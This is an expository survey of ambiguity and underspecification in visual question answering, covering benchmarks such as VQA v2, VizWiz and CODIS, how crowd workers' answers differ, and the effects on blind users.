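# Ambiguous and Underspecified Questions in Visual Question Answering

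## Visual question answering and its benchmarks

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. A person supplies a photograph and asks, for example, how many slices of pizza it shows, and a program replies with a word, a phrase or a sentence. Researchers use the task to test how well machines understand pictures, and blind people use such programs to learn what is in front of them. Many visual questions have a single right answer. Some have several because the wording fits more than one object or intention, and some cannot be answered from the image because it lacks a needed fact.

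*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2022) introduces its dataset of ambiguous visual questions with a photograph of purple daisies and the question "What kind of flowers are these?" People's answers include "daisy" and "purple", both of which are true of the flowers. Those who wrote "daisy" took "kind" to mean species, and those who wrote "purple" took it to mean colour. The wording therefore has two readings, where a reading is one of the distinct questions that an ambiguous wording could express. If the question becomes "What species of flowers are these?", only "daisy" still fits.

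### From fixed answer lists to vision-language models

Early work on visual question answering kept the task narrow. One dataset, for example, limited answers to 16 basic colours or 894 object categories. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed an open version in which people may ask anything about an image and the program gives a free-form answer. Part of the appeal was that answers were easy to grade, since about 89% of those collected were a single word, which a computer can check by matching text. But one-word answers include no explanation, so someone who answers "purple" doesn't state that they were thinking of colour.

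The first programs were even more limited in how they could answer. The baseline system from 2015 turned the image into one set of numbers and the question into another, multiplied the two together, and picked one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It could answer "daisy" or "purple", but it could not give both or ask which the person meant.

Current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that joins them. In a common design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The joining mechanism can be small. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), it is a network that converts each image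 vector into the format the language model uses for words, so that the language model processes the image and the question as one sequence.

The language model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If v stands for the image, q for the question and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q)

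For the daisies, a model might give "daisy" a probability of 0.6 as its first word and "purple" 0.3. These figures are invented, but it is common for a model's probabilities to reflect both readings while the user sees only the chosen word. A model that writes free text could instead answer "purple daisies" or ask whether the person wants the species or the colour. Whether it does either depends largely on its training, and much of the field's training and testing material is designed around a single short answer.

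### How researchers build a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers, which researchers use to compare models. Agrawal and colleagues set the pattern that most later VQA benchmarks follow. They took 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. For each photograph, three crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, wrote one question each.

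The instructions told the question writers that a smart robot could already recognise objects, places and expressions, and that their job was to "stump" it with a question any human could easily answer from the picture. In pilot studies the researchers also tried a toddler and an alien as the imaginary opponent, but the robot led to the most varied questions.

Ten workers other than the question's writer then answered each question. They had to give a brief phrase and avoid conversational language. Researchers test a model by giving it the image and the question, then scoring its answer by how many of the ten workers gave the same one.

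Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question partly because they expected people to differ. They noted that "white", "tan" and "off-white" might all be correct answers to one question. Collecting several answers helps when everyone understands the question the same way but some people answer it badly or in different words. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that more answers will outvote a careless worker, but may never produce agreement when honest workers have understood the question differently.

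In conversation the problem is usually small. A listener who is unsure what "kind" means can ask, or can work it out from what came before. The ten workers have one attempt, no earlier conversation and no access to the person who asked, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues find it unsurprising that ambiguities arise under those conditions. The usual goal in the field remains a single answer all the same, as Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) observe in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*

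### VQA v2 and VizWiz

Work on ambiguity often uses two benchmarks. VQA v2 (also written VQA 2.0) is the second edition of the dataset just described. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced it because models were scoring well without really using the picture. In the first edition, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time.

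To fix this, they paired images. For each question, a worker looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for that photograph. The resulting dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The winning system of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old dataset, scored 60.4% on the old dataset and 54.2% on the new one.

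Pairing makes the image matter but doesn't change the question's wording, so "What kind of flowers are these?" still has the same two readings when asked about a photograph of yellow tulips. Workers may also have disagreed during the pairing itself. In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers' most common answer matched the original answer, although another worker had chosen the photograph because the answer should change. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to differences between people or to mistakes.

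VizWiz differs from VQA v2 in who asks the questions and why. The people who wrote questions for VQA v2 could see the photograph, didn't need the answer and were trying to stump a machine. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that some made their questions ambiguous on purpose. The VizWiz questions come from blind people who took a photo with a phone, spoke a question about it and wanted to know the answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark from more than 31,000 of these questions in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. The askers could not check whether the photo was sharp or even showed the right object, so the workers who answered could mark an image as unsuitable or a question as unanswerable.

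Each VizWiz question had an intended reading, at least in the asker's mind, but the benchmark does not record it. The original phone application sent questions out for a quick reply, but Gurari and colleagues collected ten new reference answers per question from crowd workers who had no contact with the asker. A high score on VizWiz means that a model's answers match sighted strangers' interpretations of a blind person's question. This is useful but indirect evidence of whether the blind person got what they needed.

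### Datasets with similar names

Some of the datasets made specifically for ambiguity have similar names and are easy to mix up. The earliest of these contains no images. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) defined a task in which a system receives a factual question, finds every plausible answer, and rewrites the question once per answer so that only that answer fits. Asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, the system should return 4 November 2001 for the premiere at a London cinema and 16 November 2001 for the general release. AmbigQA is the name of the task, and the dataset of 14,042 questions is called AmbigNQ, but later papers use AmbigQA for both.

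Stengel-Eskin and colleagues applied the same idea to images, grouping people's answers by the question they address and rewriting the question for each group. Later papers date their dataset to 2023 and call it Ambiguous VQA. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses that name when introducing the data and shortens it to "AmbigVQA" in its tables. Literature searches show no separate dataset published as AmbigVQA, so the name is best treated as an abbreviation.

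The ambiguity also tends to come from different sources in the text and image versions. Many AmbigQA questions look clear until someone searches Wikipedia and finds two events or two people with the same name. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the ambiguities in their visual questions more often come from the language itself. For example, a reader can tell that "kind" could mean species or colour without looking anything up.

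Two newer datasets are also easy to confuse with earlier ones. Jang and Kim's *AQuA* (2026) introduced a dataset whose full title is also "Ambiguous Visual Question Answering", but it is separate from Ambiguous VQA and sorts its questions into four levels of ambiguity. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tests on data from AQuA and ClearVQA, a 2025 dataset, so its results are not results on Ambiguous VQA. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) introduced VQ-FocusAmbiguity, which takes 4,440 of its 5,500 questions from VizWiz and VQA v2, but scores on it are not comparable with scores on either of those datasets.

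### Training and grading

Researchers can retrain a model to treat the daisy question differently in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples of an image, a question and the desired reply, and adjust it to make that reply more probable. In preference optimisation, they give it pairs of replies to the same question, mark the better one, and adjust the model to favour replies like it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (Jian et al., 2025), the work behind ClearVQA, uses this method. In reinforcement learning from a reward, the model writes its own replies, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses this approach.

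The choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of method. Fine-tuning on images of daisies labeled only "daisy" trains a model to name species, but not to recognize that the person asking might have meant something else.

Text matching is poor at grading replies such as "They are daisies, and they are purple", so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's replies. The judge in *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of assistance for blind and visually impaired users, checks for eleven types of failure, including giving a definite answer about a blurry or ambiguous image. When a test involves clarification questions, which the model asks the user, researchers often use a simulated user, a language model that replies in the person's place. Both save a great deal of human labour, but a judge can misgrade a reply, and a simulated user may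 be more patient or better informed than a real one.

### When the asker cannot see the picture

A sighted person who asks about daisies and is told "purple" can see that the answer refers to their colour, and can ask again. A blind person holding a medicine bottle cannot check an answer this way. One VizWiz question is "What type of pills are these?", and the crowd workers agreed that its photograph was unsuitable. Even with a better photograph, the question would still be ambiguous, because the asker might want the brand, the drug, its strength or what it treats. "Painkillers" could be true but useless to a person choosing between two strengths of the same tablet. VizWiz probably contains fewer such questions than blind people ask, because Gurari and colleagues treated prescriptions as personal information and filtered them out.

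In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an application running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Participants asked it to identify medications and confirm dosages, among many other things. In 375 of 551 recorded uses, they asked follow-up questions after the first description, whereas benchmarks assume a single attempt.

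The application answered incorrectly 22.2% of the time and declined to answer 10.8% of the time, yet participants rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Some of the errors were a single wrong digit, such as 100mg instead of 200mg. In a separate study, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), one participant reported hearing "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet.

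These were mistakes about what the image showed, and neither study measured how often a system misinterpreted the question. That kind of error could be harder to catch. A person who wanted to know a drug's strength but hears only its name may ask a sighted friend to check the name against the label, find that it matches, and still not know how much to take.

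## Ambiguous, underspecified and unanswerable questions

Bhattacharya and colleagues quote the question "Has the milk expired?" from blind users of the VizWiz application. Whether it has a single right answer depends on the photograph. If the photograph shows two cartons, the user could mean either. If it shows one carton with the date facing away from the camera, the question is clear, but nobody can answer it from the picture. If the date is legible, the answer still depends on the current date, which the carton doesn't show. If the photograph is black, no short remark from the user would make the question answerable.

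Ambiguous, underspecified and unanswerable questions need different remedies, but datasets often give them the same label. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that many questions crowd workers had marked as ambiguous were clear, but the images didn't contain the answers.

### Definitions and tests

An ambiguous question has more than one plausible reading, given its image. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call a question ambiguous if the people who answered it were responding to different underlying questions. They acknowledge that this definition can miss cases, because the few people who answer a question may all happen to choose the same reading. One test for ambiguity is to rewrite the question so that one answer still fits and another no longer does. "Has the milk on the left expired?" is such a rewrite for the two cartons.

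A visually underspecified question has one reading, but the image does not show the answer. To distinguish it from an ambiguous question, one can first settle the reading and then check whether a careful viewer could find the answer in the image. If people still disagree after the question is rewritten to have only one reading, they are probably guessing at a fact the image does not show, and further rewording will not help.

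A context-dependent question is a visually underspecified question that one outside fact would settle. *Clarify or Answer* gives the example "I am driving on the left lane. Is it allowed?" The road is visible and the question is easy to understand, but the answer depends on the country. The test is to add a fact and see whether the question can then be answered. Adding "in Germany" to "Is this behavior legal?" settles it, while adding "while wearing a blue jacket" does not.

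This test depends on the tester knowing which facts matter. In another example, about parking, *Clarify or Answer* treats "on Sundays" as the missing fact and "during the afternoon" as irrelevant, although many parking restrictions apply only at certain hours. The answer to the driving example may also depend on whether the road is one-way, since driving in the left lane of a one-way road can be legal in any country.

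A question is unanswerable here if no short reply from the user could make it answerable. The reply must be something the user could know without already knowing the answer. A question about a completely black photograph is unanswerable in this sense. So is a question about whether milk has expired, if the date on the carton faces away from the camera and the user is blind and has no one to read it. A new photograph might still help in both cases. This definition is narrower than the one in VizWiz, where workers could reasonably mark a context-dependent question as unanswerable too.

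| Type of question | Readings | Does the image show the answer? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Two or more | Possibly, for each reading | Learning which reading the asker meant |
| Visually underspecified | One | No | An outside fact or a better photograph |
| Context-dependent | One | Only in combination with an outside fact | One fact the asker can supply, such as the country |
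| Unanswerable | Any number | No | No short reply, though a new photograph might help |

The types can overlap. If both cartons have their dates facing away, the question is both ambiguous and visually underspecified. Even if the person says which carton they mean, the date is still not visible. A dataset that allows only one label per question can record only one of these problems.

### Five kinds of missing context

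Context-dependent questions are hard to collect because many images that seem to need outside information do not. For *CODIS*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 377 candidate images by hand and dropped 161 because they could not find a suitable question or context. The dataset has 706 test queries based on the remaining 216 images. *Clarify or Answer*, which reuses the data, gives different counts.

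Each question in CODIS comes with two short pieces of context that lead to different answers. For example, one question is whether a photograph of falling leaves was taken in the first or second half of the year. The answer is the first half if the context is Australia, where that is when autumn falls, and the second half if it is America. Luo and colleagues also required that neither the image nor the context be enough alone to answer the question, which rules out contexts that give the answer away.

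They sort the missing facts into five kinds:

- **Location and orientation** covers the falling leaves, and also whether a train is arriving at a platform or leaving it.
- **Temporal information** covers what happened before or after the photograph. A man with his hand on a car door is probably closing it if a friend across the street is saying hello, and opening it if the friend is saying goodbye.
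- **Cultural background** includes law and custom. A man celebrating his twentieth birthday in a casino is acting legally in the UK but not in most American states.
- **Attributes** are properties that a photograph does not show, such as temperature, smell or what a device is for.
- **Relationships** are ties between people, which can determine who is who in a picture.

Some items follow the rule better than others. The context for the train is either "coming towards me" or "going away from me", which suggests the answer even without the picture. Most of the models tested got both versions right.

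The paired design also affects the scoring. For each pair, let e₁ and e₂ be 1 if the model answers correctly in the first and second context, and 0 if it does not. Over n pairs:

query accuracy = (1/2n) Σ (e₁ + e₂)

pair accuracy = (1/n) Σ (e₁ × e₂)

A model that ignores the context and gives the same answer twice can get half the queries right but none of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model, came close to this, getting 47.5% of queries and 9.1% of pairs right. GPT-4V, the best model in the test, got 56.9% and 32.3%, while five human volunteers averaged 87.7% and 86.2%. The models often favoured one answer. On a set of questions where "appropriate" and "not appropriate" were each correct 13 times, Google's Gemini answered "appropriate" 22 times and "not appropriate" twice. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

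People did worst on cultural background, getting 72.8% of pairs right, partly because they did not know the relevant laws or customs. The missing fact only helps someone who knows what follows from it. CODIS also supplies the context every time, so it tests whether a model can use a fact, but not whether the model would notice that the fact was missing.

### Sources of ambiguity

Ambiguity often arises because the asker could mean any of several objects. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, call this referential ambiguity, and their dataset consists of questions that could refer to several objects or people in the image. One example is "What color is the bus?", paired with a photograph of three buses, although "the bus" implies that there is only one. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* approaches the same problem by outlining every region of the image that the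 words could plausibly refer to.

In other cases the object is clear, but the property being asked about or the asker's intention is not. When asked "What kind of top is she wearing?" about a photograph of a woman, people answered "white", "sweater" and "long sleeve". For "How is the plane flying?", some wrote "low" and others "engines", so they disagreed about whether "how" meant the plane's height or what was propelling it. Outlining the plane would not help, since they already agree on which object the question is about.

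Spelling mistakes can also make a question ambiguous. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* attributes ambiguous questions to differences in how users express themselves, and some users make typing errors. If someone types "What colour is the bow?" about a photograph of a girl with a ribbon in her hair and a bowl in her hands, they may mean the ribbon, or they may have left the "l" off "bowl". If the girl had no ribbon, it would be clear from the image that they meant the bowl.

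### Why ordinary language leaves things out

People often leave out part of the information needed to understand what they say, and listeners usually get it from elsewhere. Pezzelle (2023), in *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP*, calls this semantic underspecification and gives the example "They put the flowers there." A listener who sees the speaker nod towards a vase on the windowsill understands the sentence at once.

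Semantic underspecification occurs when the wording of a question leaves out information, whereas a question is visually underspecified when the photograph lacks information needed to answer it. For example, "What are they doing?" does not identify "they", but it is a normal question about a photograph of people playing an unusual sport because the photograph shows who is meant. Underspecified sentences are not always ambiguous, and *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) includes a separate group of sentences that are underspecified but not ambiguous.

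Pezzelle tested this kind of wording on CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an image. "The woman is standing above the two packed suitcases" scored 0.86 for its image. Replacing "the woman is" with "they are" lowered the score to 0.74, and "They are doing something here" scored 0.46, although it was also true. For 82 of 100 images, at least one of ten descriptions taken from other images scored higher than that last sentence. The demonstration was small and used one older model, which was matching sentences to images rather than answering questions. Still, it suggests that training on detailed captions may prepare a model poorly for the way people normally talk.

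Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, offer a mathematical reason why people talk this way. They measure a listener's uncertainty about which meaning m the speaker intends by its entropy, in bits:

H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

H(M) is 1 bit when there are two equally likely meanings. H(M|C) is the average uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the context C. It is smaller than H(M) if the context provides any information about the meaning. An efficient speaker puts into words only what the listener can't infer from the context, so those words will look ambiguous to anyone who lacks the context.

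A question can be fairly clear in a shop but ambiguous in a dataset that doesn't record why it was asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people who ask a florist "What kind of flowers are these?" want to identify a plant, and mean species 95% of the time. The other half want to match a bouquet to a dress, and mean colour 95% of the time. Someone who doesn't know why the customer is asking faces two equally likely readings, or 1 bit of uncertainty. A florist who does know faces about 0.29 bits.

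The argument assumes that speaker and listener have similar knowledge and are equally able to use the context. This assumption often fails in visual question answering because crowd workers do not share the asker's situation. Testoni and colleagues add that blind askers may not realise their question is ambiguous.

### Telling ambiguity from synonyms, detail and taste

Some linguists describe a conversation as a series of questions that people raise and try to resolve. The one they are currently trying to resolve is called the question under discussion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in visual question answering is about which question is under discussion, since no earlier conversation establishes it.

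They also use a theory in which the meaning of a question is the way it divides up the possibilities. If John and Mary were the only people in the world, "Who walks?" would divide the possibilities into four: only John, only Mary, both or neither. When people see a child's blue T-shirt and the question "What kind of shirt is this?", someone who answers "blue" is choosing between colours, while someone who answers "child's" is choosing between children's and adults' shirts.

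This idea also helps separate ambiguity from other reasons that answers differ. "Round" and "circular" are synonyms, so they divide the possibilities identically. "Plane" and "Boeing" differ in detail, and the second divides the possibilities more finely, since correctly calling the aircraft a Boeing implies that it is a plane. In an ambiguous question, the divisions cut across each other, so knowing that a flower is purple does not tell you whether it is a daisy, and knowing the colour of one bus does not tell you the colour of the next.

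People can disagree on a matter of taste even when they understand the question in the same way. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues let their annotators group the answers "good" and "bad" about an outfit, because both answer the same question. Outside facts usually cannot settle a matter of taste, but it is not always clear whether a question is one. For example, one CODIS question is whether the door number 14 would make a tourist uncomfortable. The expected answer is yes for a tourist from China, where the number 4 is unlucky, and no for one from the United States, but many Chinese tourists may not mind.

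People also give different answers to difficult questions. Those counting the sheep in a crowded field may reach different totals, but they agree on what the question means, and the image contains the answer.

### Some hard cases

In the Ambiguous VQA data, people who saw a picture of a bus answered "Where is the bus going?" with "station" and "around corner". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues label the question ambiguous because "where" could mean the destination or the path. Testoni and colleagues use the same example to object that ambiguity in this dataset often comes from different levels of detail in the answers, which makes the dataset hard to use for judging models that write free text.

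The label seems right by the tests above. "Around corner" is not a less detailed way to say "station", because a bus can turn a corner without going to a station. One can also easily write a separate question for each answer, such as "What is the bus's destination?" and "Which way is the bus turning?" The destination reading may also be visually underspecified, since people often infer destinations that a picture does not show.

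The objection is stronger when applied to testing. "Around the corner, perhaps to the station" would be a reasonable reply to either reading of the question, so it would be harsh to fault a model for not asking which was meant. But if there are several buses going to different places, a reply about only one could easily mislead.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found that ambiguity in VizWiz often comes from questions like "What is this?" about a photograph of several objects. One such photograph received the answers "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". But if a single can stands in the middle of the picture with a kitchen counter behind it, most people will assume that "this" is the can. The person asking could mean the counter, but that is hardly plausible, so the question is not ambiguous in any useful sense. People may still answer at different levels of detail, such as "can", "soup"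 or "tomato soup".

Datasets differ in how they handle images in which one possible referent stands out much more than the others. Testoni and colleagues told their question writer to avoid such images. *AQuA* is based on the view that an ambiguous question does not always need clarification. An object's central position in the image is weaker evidence that the question refers to it when the photographer is blind and could not check what the camera was pointing at.

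Some questions have several readings but only one answer. If an image shows three red buses, "What color is the bus?" could refer to any of them, and "red" is correct each time. Looking for disagreement among people's answers would miss this ambiguity, but outlining the possible referents would reveal it. The ambiguity matters little to a user who only wants the colour, but it could matter to researchers testing whether a model detects that there are several buses.

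### Where the ambiguity lies

Testoni and colleagues begin with an imagined scene at a busy junction. Bob notices a vintage bus in the distance, cannot read its destination and asks Anne, "Where's the bus headed?" There are several buses around, so Anne could ask which one he means, but she knows Bob and might guess that he means the vintage one. His question is worded almost the same as the one in the disputed example. It is clear which bus the question is about when the picture shows only one, but when there are several it is unclear to a stranger, though perhaps still clear to Anne.

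So a label based on the wording alone would be unreliable. A label based on both the wording and the image is more useful, and is usually the best that dataset builders can do, because they rarely know anything about the asker. It records whether the question is ambiguous to a stranger who sees the same image, though a friend of the asker might understand it without difficulty.

The labels also depend on who is labelling. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that once people settle on one reading of a question, it becomes increasingly hard for them to see another, so one person marking a question as clear is weak evidence that it has only one reading. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues expect most of the questions in their dataset to be genuinely ambiguous, but they do not claim to have found every ambiguous question in the source data.

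It would therefore help to have several people label each question independently, listing every reading they can find and how likely each one seems. Where possible, researchers should also record what the asker meant and what the labellers knew about the situation. For the milk question, even the date of the photograph matters. Someone who replied soon afterwards through the original VizWiz application could assume the photograph was from that day, but the crowd workers who later wrote the benchmark's reference answers could not. This means a question that was answerable when the person asked it may have become context-dependent by the time it entered the dataset.

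## Why people give different answers to the same visual question

VizWiz and VQA v2 unintentionally include ambiguous questions because one person asked each question and ten strangers answered it without knowing why it was asked. The easiest way to find these questions is to look for ones whose ten answers differ. But people also give different answers because a photograph is blurred, because they prefer different words for the same thing, or because they aren't paying attention.

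### The VizWiz phone service

VizWiz began as an iPhone application that sent a blind person's photograph and spoken question to several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In *VizWiz* (2010), Bigham, Jayant and colleagues reported a trial in which 11 blind people asked 82 questions. The software began recruiting workers while the user was still taking the photograph, and gave them old questions to answer until the new one arrived. The first answer took a little over two minutes on average.

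Of the 82 questions, 22 were about colour, the most common subject, and another 14 were open requests such as "What is this?" Only 55 had a photograph good enough to answer from. Most of the other photographs were too dark or too blurred.

Even this small trial produced answers that differed for reasons other than ambiguity. When one participant asked what a can was, workers replied "chickpeas", "beans" and "Goya Beans", which differ only in detail. When another asked what temperature an oven was set to, workers replied 425, 400 and 450 degrees. The workers all understood the question, but the dial was hard to see.

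The application opened to the public in May 2011. Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013) report in *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* that 5,329 people asked 40,748 questions in the application's first year. The researchers sorted a random sample of 1,000 questions by type. About 41% asked the workers to identify something, 24% asked for a description and 17% asked them to read text. The remaining 17% were mostly recordings with no usable question.

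More than half of the identification questions gave no hint about the object, so roughly a quarter of the whole sample amounted to "What is this?" Others were more specific, such as whether a drink was diet or regular Pepsi. These shares are approximate because a second person who sorted 50 of the questions agreed only moderately with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

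The photographs were often poor. A researcher scored each one out of five, taking off a point for each fault, such as blur, bad lighting or an object partly outside the frame. Only 18% scored five.

Users could sometimes make up for a bad photograph by taking another. One user sent a series of pictures of a packaged meal with the question "How do I cook this?" For one picture, workers replied that the box was mostly out of frame, and for another, that the instructions were probably on the other side. The user got the instructions after more than ten minutes.

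### The 2018 benchmark

Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions through the application and agreed to share 48,169 of them for research. Gurari and colleagues removed questions that might identify someone or show indecent content, as well as recordings of fewer than two words, leaving 31,173 for the benchmark.

People spoke their questions for VizWiz, so many are chatty or incomplete. Some recordings started late, which produced questions like "oven set to thanks?" About 28% of VizWiz questions begin with an uncommon first word, compared with 13% in VQA v2. The median VizWiz question is five words long, and the most common is still "What is this?"

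The workers who wrote the reference answers were all in the United States. In *Supplementary Materials*, Gurari, Li and colleagues list the steps for cleaning up those answers, including correcting spelling and deleting articles and filler words, so that "a red shirt" and "red shirt" would match.

Gurari and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if at least five of the ten workers marked the image as unsuitable or the question as unanswerable. By this rule, 28.63% of the questions are unanswerable. The cut-off affects studies of disagreement because if four workers say a label is illegible and six guess at it, the question counts as answerable, and its ten answers look like a difference of opinion.

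### What the asker cannot see

One participant in the 2010 trial asked "What color is this neck pillow?" Her photograph showed two pillows of different colours, and the workers could tell from the word "neck" which one she meant. If she had asked about "this pillow", they would have had to guess. A sighted person would see both pillows on the screen and could add a word to tell them apart, but a blind person may not know that the second pillow is there.

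The question "What is this?" can also be ambiguous. Someone holding a can knows from touch what "this" refers to, so the question seems clear to them, but the photograph may include a box and a bottle on the counter behind the can.

Some VizWiz users added details to prevent confusion. One asked "Which one of these two bags would be appropriate for a gift?" and added "The small one or the tall one?" This person knew there were two bags and how they differed. People can only rule out alternatives they know about, and a photo often includes things the user doesn't know are there.

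The asker's purpose can also be hidden. Bigham and colleagues noticed that people sometimes asked for the label of one can after another because they were looking for a particular soup. A worker who correctly identifies the first can answers the question but doesn't help much with the search. Asking "Where is the tomato soup?" with a photograph of the whole shelf would have worked better.

Ambiguity in VQA v2 has other causes, because its question writers could see the pictures. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example "Where are the baby elephants?", which people answered with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". All three could be true at once. The writer didn't need to find the elephants, so had no reason to specify what kind of location would help.

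### How often people disagree

In *Visual Question*, Gurari and Grauman (2016) measured disagreement on 369,861 questions about photographs from the first version of the VQA dataset. They counted the different answers to each question, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. Most questions had no more than three different answers. One was the most common number, followed by two and then three.

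They also counted only answers that several people had given independently. In 1% of questions, no two people gave the same answer, and in 5% no three people did. One of the more extreme cases of disagreement was "Why is the woman's head blurry?", whose answers included "photoshop", "ghost", "underage" and "no".

At least nine of the ten people agreed on 51.6% of the questions, but this varied with the kind of answer:

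| Kind of answer | Share of questions | All ten agree | At least nine agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38% | 54% | 74% |
| Number | 12% | 35% | 49% |
| Other | 50% | 22% | 35% |

Yes-or-no questions allow only two answers, so people's answers rarely differ because of synonyms or level of detail. But people who all say "yes" may have different objects in mind, as may people who all say "red" about the three red buses.

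Gurari and Grauman then tried to predict disagreement before anyone had answered. They labelled a question as agreed if at least nine people gave the same answer. They trained on 248,349 questions and tested on the other 121,512. Their best system was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs were an estimate of how many objects stood out in the image, the question's length, and its first two words.

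To evaluate the system, they ranked the test questions by its predicted likelihood of disagreement. Precision is the share of flagged questions on which people disagreed, and average precision combines precision over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores about the same as the overall rate of disagreement, here a little under half. The random forest scored 12 percentage points higher than a method that used a VQA model's uncertainty about its own answer.

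Most of the system's success in predicting whether people would agree came from the question's wording. It confidently predicted agreement on questions that began "what room" and disagreement on those that began "why", and the image helped only with counting. These predictions are useful for deciding how many people to ask. In a simulation, giving extra workers to the questions with the highest predicted disagreement captured the same variety of answers with about 20% less human effort. But predictions based on a question's first two words can't account for what a particular photograph shows, such as whether it contains one pillow or two.

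### Nine reasons for different answers

Gurari and Grauman's labels show that people disagreed, but not why. Bhattacharya and colleagues collected reasons for the disagreement on 44,955 questions, 29,921 from VizWiz and 15,034 from VQA v2. They excluded questions whose ten answers were all identical.

Five crowd workers looked at each question with its image and all ten answers, and ticked every reason they thought explained the differences, with at least one required. The list had nine reasons plus "other", and a pilot on 100 questions had found no other reasons to add. Workers first had to label a practice example correctly. A reason counted if at least two of the five ticked it.

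The results for the two datasets were roughly as follows:

| Reason | Meaning | VizWiz | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality image | Blurred, too small or nothing visible | 24% | 3% |
| Answer not present | Good image that does not show the answer | 34% | 22% |
| Invalid | No proper question | 18% | 15% |
| Difficult | Needs expertise or a lot of effort | 3% | 12% |
| Ambiguous | Good image and valid question with several valid interpretations | 75% | 95% |
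| Subjective | Asks for an opinion | 5% | 14% |
| Synonyms | Same idea in different words | 67% | 65% |
| Level of detail | Same idea, more or less specific | 72% | 69% |
| Spam | Inadequate answer to a simple question | 1% | 1% |

The figures for low-quality images and difficulty are those Bhattacharya and colleagues report for each dataset. The others are estimates, which may be off by a few percentage points. They are based on the reported scores for random guessing, which should be close to the share of test questions with each label. For the two datasets combined, the reported figures are 81.3% for ambiguity, 72.9% for level of detail, 68.3% for synonyms and 1.1% for spam.

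Poor photographs are about nine times as common a reason for different answers in VizWiz as in VQA v2, as one would expect when the photographers can't check their pictures. Difficulty is about four times as common a reason in VQA v2, whose question writers were trying to stump a machine. The other reasons rank similarly in both datasets, and Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasise how alike the datasets are despite their different origins.

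The ambiguity percentages for VQA v2 and VizWiz leave out questions on which everyone agreed, so the higher rate in VQA v2 doesn't show that sighted crowd workers ask more ambiguous questions than blind people do. Only about 3% of VizWiz questions had ten identical answers. In the first edition of VQA, about 36% did, based on the agreement table above. If VQA v2 is similar, about 61% of all its questions would be labeled ambiguous, a lower share than in VizWiz.

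Most questions also had more than one reason for their differing answers. The most common number was three, usually ambiguity, synonyms and level of detail. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that ambiguity leaves people unsure how specific to be and which word to choose, and they give the answers "money", "currency" and "10 dollar bill" as an example. But people could give these different answers even if they all understood the question as asking what the object is.

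The labels for invalid questions have a similar problem. Workers who marked a question as invalid usually also marked the answer as missing from the image. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that people call a question invalid when they can't find its answer. But a question like "When is the expiration date?" is still valid when the photograph shows the wrong side of the carton.

The rule that two of five workers are enough makes generous labelling more likely. Suppose each worker has a 30% chance of wrongly ticking "ambiguous" for a question with only one reading. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two do so is:

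1 − 0.7⁵ − (5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.47

The 30% is invented, but workers had a reason to tick the "ambiguous" box. They had just been asked to explain why ten answers didn't match, and "ambiguous" is a natural label for a question that has confused people. They also disagreed with each other a fair amount. The typical worker's average agreement with the others, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5.

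Bhattacharya and colleagues also trained a network to predict why answers differ, using the image, the question and a VQA model's guesses at the answers. The guesses help because a model that rates "pillows" and "blanket" as similarly likely already captures some of the uncertainty. In VizWiz, the network's average precision was 77% for a missing answer, compared with 34% for random guessing, and 66% for low-quality images, compared with 24%.

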